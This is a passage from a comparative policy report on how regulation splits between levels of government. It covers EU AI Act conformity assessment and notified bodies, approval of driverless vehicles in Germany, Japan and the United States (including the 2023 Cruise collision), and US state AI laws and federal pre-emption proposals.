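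The committee's phrase leaves open whether a prosecutor could approve a search, because Italian magistrates include prosecutors as well as judges. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case from Estonia, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve access to phone location data for it. Sweden's split, with courts approving searches for investigations, fits that ruling fairly well. An Italian system in which the investigating prosecutor approved the search would be easier to challenge.

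Ritzau's *Danish police granted facial recognition use* reports that Denmark's government and several other parties agreed to let police use face recognition on recorded images in serious cases, but not live. Denmark is an odd comparison, though, because a treaty opt-out exempts it from this part of the Act.

Differences would remain even if every country copied Sweden's wording. The four-year test depends on national criminal codes, so the same act can justify a search in one country but not in another. The Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to diverge for this reason. National authorities must send the Commission yearly figures on how many requests were approved or refused, so it will be able to see some of the divergence.

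### Who tests a high-risk system

For most of the high-risk tier, no government or outside tester checks the product before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the assessment procedures, which the Omnibus has since revised for regulated products.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration, justice | The provider |
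| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A *notified body* is a testing organisation, usually a private company, that a member state has designated. The provider pays it and may choose any such body in the Union. Its certificate counts in every member state, an arrangement called mutual recognition. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the national market surveillance authority does this job instead.

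The first row covers many of the systems that could do an ordinary person the most harm, including those that screen job applicants. *EU AI Act conformity assessment* describes their route as internal control with no third party. The provider attests to its own compliance and must document its work, and an authority can investigate later. In China, a company also assesses its own model, but an official then tests it. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the systems in the first row, but it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the extra work.

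Late standards make that shortage worse. Until harmonised standards or official substitutes exist for biometrics, every provider of a biometric system needs an outside assessment. To add assessors, the Omnibus lets bodies that already certify products such as medical devices, and that have shown certain competences, assess the AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains AI.

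### What happened with medical devices

Europe has relied on notified bodies for medical devices since the 1990s, so there is a record to judge them by. *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (Deborah Cohen, BMJ, 2012) describes an undercover test by the BMJ, a British medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph. Reporters posed as representatives of an invented company and sought approval for a nonexistent metal hip. Its design file resembled that of a real implant that its maker had already recalled. A notified body in Slovakia indicated that it would approve the hip.

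One sting cannot show how common such leniency was, especially since the reporters were looking for a weak tester. But a manufacturer with a bad product would look for a weak tester too, and under mutual recognition it only has to find one. A Slovak certificate would have let surgeons anywhere in the Union use the hip. The testers also compete for manufacturers' fees.

The fake hip came soon after a scandal over the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which had filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German notified body certified its quality system. The two cases led to two rounds of reform. In 2013 the Commission arranged for its own experts and those of other member states to join national authorities when they assess a notified body, and recommended unannounced visits to manufacturers. A new regulation, passed in 2017 and applied from May 2021, required every notified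 body to reapply for designation, raised the standard of clinical evidence, and had expert panels examine assessments of some of the riskiest devices.

There is fairly good evidence that the old system was too weak. In a 2016 BMJ study, Thomas Hwang and colleagues followed 309 devices that reached the European market between 2005 and 2010. Of those approved first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. The first reforms did not end the problem. In a later sting, the Dutch television reporter Jet Schouten presented netting from a mandarin bag as a pelvic mesh and found testers open to certifying it.

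The success of the 2017 regulation is harder to judge. Some notified bodies left the market, the rest became much stricter, and manufacturers queued for certificates. In 2023 the Union extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk, so that hospitals would not lose access to them. The reform clearly slowed approval, but many devices on sale still hold certificates from the old system, and any gain in safety will take years to measure. The AI Act's designers started with the stricter model, so the Act may lead to similar queues.

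### Which countries are ready

Each member state must name at least one notifying authority, which designates and supervises the testers, and a market surveillance authority, which polices systems already in use. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and most countries missed it. Ireland was an exception, with about 15 authorities in place that September (Kroet, 2025, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses' AI Act compliance*).

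That month only Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had a single point of contact for the Act (Technology's Legal Edge, *Ready, set, regulate*, 2025). The Commission's list had grown to just eight countries by March 2026, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). Progress then picked up, and by 17 June the tracker artificialintelligenceact.eu listed nine states with both kinds of authority, 12 with partial arrangements and six that had named none.

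Identifying the late countries is harder because trackers count different things. The *EU AI Act Member State Transposition Status Tracker 2026* (2026), from the anonymous site Agent Liability EU, deserves some caution. In April it listed Cyprus, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Malta as finished or nearly so, with Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain close behind. It put the other 18 further back. By elimination, these include France, Germany, Poland and Sweden, but also Latvia, which already had a contact point. Sweden passed its face recognition law within weeks of that count, so it evidently moved faster on a power its police wanted than on supervising the AI industry.

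A country without a notifying authority cannot designate testers under the Act. Its companies can still get certificates abroad, so a delay in setting up an authority need not keep their products off the market. But the countries that set theirs up first will decide who does the early testing.

The Omnibus also moves some supervision to the Commission's AI Office, which now has exclusive power, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and over AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that is worried about one of these systems has to ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

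## Driverless vehicles in Germany, Japan and the United States

Vehicle law split power between levels of government long before AI law did, and it still governs most AI in European cars. Driverless vehicles make the split easy to compare across Germany, Japan and the United States because all three are dealing with the same kind of machine.

Engineers grade automated driving by level. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some situations, but a human must take over within seconds when the system signals. At Level 4, the system drives within fixed conditions, such as one route in clear weather, and nobody needs to take over because it stops the vehicle somewhere safe if it reaches the limits of those conditions. The three countries divide control of Level 4 vehicles as follows.

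| | Who clears the vehicle | Who allows it on particular roads | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal motor authority | Authority under Land (state) law | Each body, for its own approval |
| Japan | National transport ministry | Prefectural public safety commission | The commission, or a local police chief for up to 30 days |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies it | The state, if it requires permission at all | The state, for its own permit; the federal regulator, through recalls |

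### Germany: a permit for the car and another for the area

Germany's parliament legalised Level 4 driving in 2021, and an ordinance set out the detailed procedure in 2022. Both the vehicle and the area where it operates need approval. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor authority, decides on the vehicle. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists what the vehicle must be able to do. It has to obey traffic law without constant supervision, recognise its own limits, and stop safely if it loses its radio link. A human technical supervisor watches from outside and can suggest a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must not carry out one that would endanger people. If it cannot avoid putting someone's life at risk, it may not choose between people by their personal characteristics.

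The authority responsible under Land law then approves the operating area, except on federal trunk roads that the federation manages itself, where a federally owned motorway company does so. A Bundestag committee added the wording that gives the company this role. According to a Bundestag paper on the bill, the Bundesrat, which represents the Länder, had objected that the original bill left unclear which authority was responsible.

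The state (Land) authority examines whether the operating area suits the vehicle. The law does not specify what an operating area must look like, because legislators wanted to allow many kinds. In 2024 the federal transport ministry published assessment criteria so that the Länder would decide consistently, but these are only a recommendation. Two Länder can therefore lawfully set different requirements for the same vehicle on similar streets.

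The Land authority may not reopen the KBA's judgement of the vehicle. It confirms that a vehicle permit exists and does not retest the driving system. When the ordinance was in draft, Bundesrat committees proposed that an applicant with a foreign permit should also show the KBA's finding that the permit was equivalent to a German one, because they believed only the KBA had the expertise to judge this. Each body can revoke its own approval under the general rules of German administrative law, so a Land can close its streets to a vehicle that keeps its federal permit. An operator that carries paying passengers needs a further permit under passenger transport law.

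So far the Länder have had almost nothing to decide. On 27 April 2026 the KBA told the parliament's research service that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. Driverless projects run on testing permits, which the KBA also issues, and local control is much weaker in testing than in regular service. In August 2026 AEE Mobility's *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA* reported that a Chinese company could now test robotaxis in cities throughout Germany, not just in particular towns or on particular routes.

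Vehicles built without a driver's seat have the opposite problem. Fischer (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, described one such driving platform. A testing permit requires someone on the spot who can override the system at any time, so the engineers would have to add a driver's position. An individual licence would need an exemption from the ordinary vehicle rules, and whether it is granted depends on the responsible authority in each Land.

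Growing supply may soon test the regular approval route. MOIA's *Europe's first industrially produced roboshuttle with Mobileye technology enters pre-series production* (2026) announced that Volkswagen's Hanover plant would build around 500 autonomous vans over the year. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz both wanted to launch robotaxis for business customers in 2026. A manufacturer can also get an EU-wide type approval for a small series, limited to 1,500 vehicles a year. That approval covers the vehicle across the whole Union, but national and local authorities still control the streets.

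### Japan: one cart from application to service

Japan has issued more approvals, though for much smaller services. The first was for electric carts in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture. The carts follow a buried cable along about two kilometres of a former railway line, carrying passengers at up to 12 km/h. The service began in May 2023, weeks after the new permit law took effect.

The clearest account of the procedure is *特定自動運行に係る許可制度に関する解釈及び運用上の留意事項について* (2023), a Kagoshima prefectural police notice that explains the national law to officers. Applied to Eiheiji, the procedure works as follows.

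1. The transport ministry checks the automated driving device against the national safety standard. It then issues a certificate of the conditions in which the device may be used. For a cart that follows a cable, these could include a detectable magnetic signal and no heavy rain or dense fog.
2. The operator applies to the prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian body that oversees the police. Its plan must give the exact route, a timetable, the passengers it expects, the weather in which it will stop running, and the staff who will respond to a breakdown. Officers should not accept vague entries such as "daytime".
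3. The commission asks the transport minister whether the cart really has a Level 4 device and whether the plan stays within the certified conditions.
4. It asks the mayor whether the service would benefit local residents. It may also consult the governor, the road manager, academics or a residents' association.
5. The commission decides, publishes the permit, and normally publishes the opinions it received. It can attach conditions, for example on seat belts or the number of passengers.
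6. During service a trained supervisor monitors the carts, either on board or from a control room with live pictures and sound. If there is an accident, the supervisor calls the emergency services and, if working remotely, sends someone to the scene.

The permit depends on five criteria, which the National Police Agency summarises in *自動運転の実現に向けた警察の取組について* (2025). The vehicle must be capable of driverless operation, the plan must follow the vehicle's certified conditions, and the operator must be able to perform the duties that software cannot. The service must not seriously obstruct other traffic, and must carry people or goods in a way that improves local convenience or welfare.

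A prefecture can therefore refuse a safe service because it does nothing for the people who live there. The reason given in the Kagoshima notice is that a slow cart may hold people up even when the service meets the traffic criterion, so they should get something in return. If the mayor objects, the commission must take the objection into account but may still grant the permit.

The commission has limited power over the vehicle. The ministry's standard covers the driving duties that the device can perform, and the commission examines how staff will handle the rest, such as rescuing an injured person or moving a stranded vehicle. To assess the vehicle, officers compare documents and consult the minister, but they do not run their own driving test.

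The commission, however, is responsible for revocation. If the operator breaks traffic law or no longer meets the criteria, the commission can order changes, suspend the permit for up to six months, or cancel it. In an emergency, the local police chief can suspend it for up to 30 days without a prior hearing, but must hear the operator within five days. An accident alone is not grounds for cancelling a permit. Under the notice, police are to suspend the service immediately if the vehicle's behaviour seems to have caused the accident, since a certified device should not cause accidents and a legal breach is therefore likely. They may not suspend it if another car hits the vehicle while it waits at a red light.

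Permits matter even more because there may be nobody to punish under criminal law. According to the notice, this may be the case when a programming error makes a vehicle speed and nobody caused or ignored the fault intentionally or through negligence.

In Japan, a permit is valid only in the prefecture that issued it, so a route that crosses a prefectural border needs two. But an operator that loses its permit in one prefecture cannot get another anywhere in the country for five years, and neither can a company run by the directors who were in office when the problem arose.

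Within months, in October 2023, one of Eiheiji's carts hit a parked bicycle. The service stayed closed until March 2024 and then resumed, as a system with temporary suspension should allow.

Japan has still issued few permits for driverless vehicles. The chair of the National Public Safety Commission counted seven in early 2025. By May 2026 there were 12, according to *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), a plan adopted by デジタル社会推進会議, a government council on digital policy. They cover 10 of the 47 prefectures, and two are in Shiojiri. More than 60 places ran trials in the year to March 2026, so most trials have not led to a permit.

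The roadmap attributes the limited use of Level 4 mainly to technical limits and cost, rather than to strict prefectures. In many of the areas the government selected for support, a human still has to take over at station forecourts, on right turns or around parked cars, so the vehicle cannot complete its whole route at Level 4. Costs are also higher than for ordinary buses. In August 2026 the transport ministry agreed to fund 37 local projects that aim to reach Level 4 by March 2028, so the commissions should soon have more applications to judge.

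Japan's national rules are changing too. In November 2026 the ministry proposed a new class for vehicles that cannot exceed 6 km/h without their automated device, which would cover vehicles with no driver's seat, the news site 日本時事新聞 reported. Japan is also moving towards an international benchmark. Under a 2024 United Nations document, an automated system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to a National Police Agency paper of May 2026, and negotiators are working on a binding version. The benchmark does not specify a number of crashes per kilometre.

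### The United States: no federal test of the driver

In the United States, manufacturers certify under a 1966 statute that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal government does not approve cars before they go on sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks compliance afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls.

US federal safety standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives. A company can add a driverless system to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals without NHTSA's approval. To remove controls that a standard requires, it needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

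Under the same statute, a state standard must be identical to any federal standard for the same aspect of performance, so California cannot require stronger brakes than the federal standard does. But no federal standard covers driving software, so states have regulated it through their traditional powers over licensing, registration, insurance and traffic.

Two California agencies regulate driverless vehicles. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. An applicant certifies that the car meets federal standards or has an exemption, defines the roads and conditions it is designed for, and gives police and firefighters instructions for dealing with it. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers, decides whether the company may carry the public and charge fares.

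By October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had given deployment permits to Nuro, Waymo, Cruise and Mercedes-Benz, whose Level 3 system still needs a driver. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had let only Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides. Cities have no vote in these decisions, and in August 2023 the CPUC voted three to one to let both companies run paid driverless services across San Francisco at all hours, despite city officials' objections. The city's fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents that year in which robotaxis got in its way.

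### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

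Much of the aftermath concerned what Cruise told regulators. Its staff met the DMV the next day and played a video. The DMV later wrote that it had seen only the footage up to the first stop, learned of the dragging from another agency, and received the full recording on 13 October. A report Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that employees had meant to show regulators the whole video, but that connection problems had interfered in some meetings and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud, which left regulators to notice it for themselves.

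The regulators acted on different parts of the problem.

- **The DMV** suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It gave two reasons: the vehicles were not safe for public operation, and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.
- **The CPUC** suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver on the same day. It later pursued the company for misleading it, and the case ended in a settlement of $112,500.
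- **NHTSA** had opened an investigation into the way Cruise cars behaved near pedestrians. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a crash. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging.

Federal prosecutors also brought a case over the false crash report, which Cruise settled with a $500,000 penalty in November 2024. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

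California's suspension had no legal force elsewhere. Cruise also had driverless cars in Arizona, Texas and Florida, and none of those states suspended the company. Texas had no permit to suspend, because a 2017 law let driverless cars run if they were registered, insured and able to obey traffic law, and it stopped cities from adding rules. Cruise voluntarily paused driverless operations nationwide on 26 October. That pause protected people in Austin from a fault found in San Francisco, and the recall later did so by changing the software in the whole fleet.

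If Cruise had been a Japanese operator, losing its permit in one prefecture would have barred it from all the others. A suspension would have applied only locally, as in the United States. The American system relies on NHTSA to act nationally, but a recall is a way to fix a defect, not to decide whether the company should be on the road at all.

### Texas, California and Congress since Cruise

Texas has since moved closer to California. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, requires companies to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department before running driverless vehicles commercially. The requirement took effect in 2026. A company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe stop after a failure, and must supply a plan for emergency services. The process is still mostly self-attestation, but the department can now restrict, suspend or cancel the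 authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

Companies had already started operating driverless vehicles before the change. Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, and Tesla began robotaxi rides in Austin without a safety monitor in January 2026, according to the デジタル社会推進会議 roadmap. By March 2026, Waymo had expanded to ten large American cities.

Starting in July 2026, a 2024 California law lets police give a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Before that, police had no driver to ticket when they stopped an empty car. The law also requires companies to keep their vehicles away from an emergency scene when responders ask. California had long excluded heavy trucks from driverless permits, but in April 2025 its DMV proposed allowing them.

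Congress has tried for years to limit state regulation of driverless vehicles. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems and eventually raised the exemption cap from 2,500 vehicles to 100,000. It died in the Senate. A bill with the same name appeared in February 2026. As introduced, it required manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, and again restricted state rules on performance. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in 2025, would have overridden state laws that require a human on board trucks travelling between states.

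### One rule or many

Companies argue that the same software should not have to be approved again at every border. They have a point, since a driverless lorry loses most of its benefit if it has to stop at a state line because the next state requires a driver. The argument also applies in Germany, where Volkswagen's software company CARIAD is lobbying for a common rule on operating areas across the Länder, according to Lobbyregister's *Unterstützung autonome Fahrzeuge in Deutschland zuzulassen ("Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren")* (2026). The German industry association Bitkom wants fewer duplicate checks and clearer responsibilities, according to its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026).

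No driverless vehicle in Germany had passed the federal stage of approval by April 2026, so local approval does not explain why such vehicles are scarce there. Studies and companies cited by the parliament's research service mostly attribute the scarcity to the lack of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards, which keeps manufacturers from selling enough vehicles abroad. In the United States, differing state laws clearly cost money, but Waymo, the company furthest ahead, still reached ten cities.

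Cities and states have the stronger case for regulating local conditions. A fire chief learns within days that robotaxis are blocking fire engines, a problem that a federal brake standard would never reveal. States can also act faster. California's DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road 22 days after the collision, two weeks before the recall. But the DMV and NHTSA both relied on Cruise's account of the crash, and a second regulator provides an independent check only if it can obtain the recordings itself.

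The dispute over federal and state powers in the United States is hard to settle because driving software is both part of the car, which the federal government regulates, and the driver, which the states regulate. A rule that driverless cars must give way to fire engines is therefore both a traffic law and a performance requirement. A federal ban on state "performance" rules could remove ordinary traffic powers from the states, depending on how courts read it.

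Japan's and Germany's laws avoid much of this by having the national government test the driving system first and leaving routes, hours and emergency plans to the local level. If the United States did the same, states would have little reason to judge the software again. However, it matters whether the federal test is in place before state rules are blocked. The 2017 bill would have blocked state performance rules at once while giving NHTSA two years to write a rule on safety assessments. In the meantime, California's regulators would have had to show that their permits were not performance rules, and no federal permit would have existed to replace them.

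## United States: federal model rules and state laws on AI use

Permits for driverless cars are unusual in American AI law because most state AI laws let companies decide when their systems are ready, without advance approval. These laws impose duties on the companies that build or use a system, such as telling job applicants that software scored their applications, and rely on the state attorney general to sue companies that don't comply.

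For most AI in the United States, nobody approves deployment the way BreastScreen NSW or a Japanese public safety commission does. A state attorney general usually learns of a system after somebody complains, and the absence of a lawsuit doesn't amount to approval, because the office may not know the system exists. The federal government writes guidance and the states enforce duties, which is a looser division than one between standard-setting and deployment approval.

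A few rules come closer to deployment approval. Utah's sandbox lets a company negotiate terms with the state before a trial begins. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. But the employer picks and pays the auditor, and the tool does not have to reach any particular score.

### Borrowing a standard from NIST

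The closest thing to a national standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 as voluntary advice. It has no pass mark and sorts the work into four functions: *govern* (decide who is responsible), *map* (work out what the system is for and whom it could hurt), *measure* (test it) and *manage* (deal with the worst risks first). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, describes how an organisation should manage its AI, and private auditors can certify a company against it. Neither document sets an acceptable error rate for a hiring tool.

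Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, a general AI law passed in 2024, covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess each system's impact and run a risk programme. The statute named the NIST framework and ISO 42001 as standards for judging whether that programme was reasonable. A company that complied was presumed in court to have taken reasonable care. European law uses the same kind of presumption, but the EU asked its standards bodies to write standards for the purpose, while Colorado adopted guidance that NIST had never meant as law.

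The Colorado law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" while signing it, and legislators later moved the start to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI then sued, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The attorney general had already agreed to hold off on enforcing it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies from January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it.

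Suppose a woman applies to rent a flat in Denver, and the landlord uses software that scores tenants. Under the new law:

1. The software company tells the landlord what the tool is for, its known limitations and harmful uses, how to monitor it, and what categories of data went into training it, as far as the company knows.
2. The landlord tells applicants, by a public notice or a link, that software will influence the decision.
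3. If the landlord refuses her, or offers much worse terms than similar applicants get, she must receive an explanation within 30 days, including the part the software played.
4. She can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overrule the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not simply default to the software's output.
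5. If either company breaks these rules, only the attorney general can enforce them, and usually has to allow 60 days to fix the problem first. She has no right to sue under this law herself.

The new law does not require anyone in this sequence to test the software for bias. It dropped the risk programmes and impact assessments in which NIST's framework had a role. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the statute voids contract clauses that would make one party pay for another's discriminatory use of such tools. The law also leaves some oversight to other regulators. It largely exempts medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, and generally treats insurers that follow Colorado's own rules on insurance algorithms as compliant.

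Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully or infringe constitutional rights. Here too, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. A company is not liable if it finds the violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, a 2024 supplement to the framework, or with another recognised framework.

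That shield may not matter often in court. A company breaks the Texas law only if it intends the harm, and one that sets out to discriminate is unlikely to be running a careful NIST programme. The clause probably has more effect outside court, by giving companies a reason to adopt the framework and keep records.

Borrowing from NIST also gives the federal government influence over state law. Texas refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so a federal edit changes what protects companies there. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. A state that relies on NIST gets expertise it could not afford but has no say over the text. States can reduce this dependence by accepting other recognised frameworks, as Colorado did and Texas does.

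### State laws on frontier models

Three states have also legislated on the most powerful general-purpose systems, usually called *frontier models*. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, explain how it draws on national and international standards, and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which starts in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports.

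Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill shortly before June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The governor has since set up a group within the state government to explore further regulation, according to Szalinski's *Illinois Governor Creates Cabinet to Explore AI Regulation* (2026).

Neither California nor New York requires developers to get a license before releasing a model. Both states rely on self-attestation, in which the developer sets its own threshold for unacceptable danger and the state can fine it for misleading the public about that threshold or ignoring it.

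### Where the federal proposals draw the line

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump tried to limit those laws by executive order. Because an executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself, it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the ones it found onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. It also asked for a draft federal statute that would pre-empt conflicting state laws but spare state rules on child safety, most state decisions about data centres, and each state's own purchasing and use of AI. Under such a statute, a state could still decide how its welfare office uses an algorithm but might be unable to regulate a private landlord's use of one.

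Members of Congress have drawn the line in other places.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 (asks Congress for a statute) | AI laws that conflict with national policy | Child safety, most data-centre decisions, their own use of AI |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Laws on use or deployment |
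| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk | Laws on businesses and people using AI, general laws, protection of minors, procurement |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Stricter rules |
| Senate draft, as reported in September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public | Not yet public |

The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It was 269 pages long, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A document from Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning that a federal standard enforced by state attorneys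 general would replace them. The bill itself did not distinguish this from pre-emption.

After seven weeks of comments, the two sponsors reworked part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. A machine-written summary of what appears to be the same bill, on the bill tracker PRIA, says it would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan's November revision removes that limit on states, so California could keep a stricter rule than the federal one.

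A bill under negotiation in the Senate would go furthest in giving the central government a veto. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on Reuters' reporting, says the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. In September, the negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests and had not published the bill's text.

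### One rule on both sides of the line

The June draft works only if courts can distinguish laws on AI development from laws on AI use, a division that Fu and Phillips-Robins offered as a natural starting point. Colorado's new statute is a good test because its title describes a law about the use of decision-making software, but the first step in the Denver example requires the developer to describe its training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Trahan's office counted it among the laws the draft would pre-empt.

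Colorado could correctly argue that its rule depends on use, because the duty applies only if the developer marketed, configured or sold the tool for consequential decisions, and the information goes to the landlord, not the public. A developer could also correctly answer that training is finished before any landlord signs a contract, so it must track its data from the start to comply.

The draft would spare laws "related to" use or deployment, and Colorado probably has the better case on that wording. But a state could then protect nearly any rule on development by tying it to a use. If courts read the exemption narrowly to prevent this, they would damage the deployment rules that Congress meant to spare, because some of those rules depend on information from developers. The landlord has to tell a refused applicant what kinds of personal data the software used, but only as far as the developer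 has supplied that information. The human reviewer also needs to know the tool's limitations, which few landlords could work out alone.

Some companies are hard to classify as either model makers or AI users. A firm that adapts another company's general model to rank job applicants and sells the result to employers counts as a developer under Colorado law, even if it has trained nothing itself.

Risk can also change after development ends. At a meeting of state insurance regulators in August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, described a British government test on simulated cyberattacks. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units in which models process text) improved performance by 59% without retraining. Imsirovic said that approving the model may therefore not be the same as approving the deployment, according to minutes published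 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026).

The July bill avoids much of the difficulty by dividing authority according to the type of harm. Colorado's rule concerns homes and jobs, not catastrophe, so it would survive whether a court called it a rule on development or on use. But companies would still face different state rules on everything outside the three federal areas.

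### Arguments over pre-emption

The White House argues that complying with fifty state regimes is costly and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. The December order singled out Colorado's 2024 law, warning that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. That example no longer applies, because the replacement law requires notices and reviews but does not restrict the software's scores. The argument about borders is stronger for frontier models. A developer normally releases one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone, and Texas voters have no say in California's decisions.

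Companies stress cost and uncertainty, and Colorado's experience partly supports them, since firms spent two years preparing for requirements that the state then repealed. State officials can answer that the legislature corrected its own mistake before the law applied to anyone, while a bad federal rule would have bound all fifty states and taken longer to undo. The argument for uniform rules also has support among Democrats. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Peters backed the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork".

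State officials' best argument is that state protections should not be removed before there are federal ones to replace them. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the proposed moratorium in 2025 largely for this reason. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that six months after Trump's order, states were increasingly passing AI laws while Congress stalled. The argument is much weaker against a bill that creates federal duties when it removes state ones. It still applies to the order's court cases, because striking down a state law puts nothing in its place.

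Some groups that want stricter oversight have changed their positions as the bills changed. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, also had concerns about the June draft, but praised the July bill in a statement on Capitol Releases for "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". In effect, they accept that states will give up some power over frontier developers in return for audits that few states could organise. That is reasonable if the audits are rigorous. However, a federal ceiling on state rules could stay in place after the agency behind it loses its budget or its willingness to act. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would avoid that risk but give companies less of the uniformity they want.

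### Washington checks releases itself

While Congress debated, the executive branch began to control some releases directly. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were not restored until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

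If so, the central government is approving products itself, without the published standard that a split normally starts from. Chinese companies can at least read the national test before they apply, but American developers have no equivalent. In early November, The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Secrecy may be justified for tests on biological weapons or hacking, but it also means that states cannot tell what the federal government has already checked, so they cannot decide what is left for them to check.

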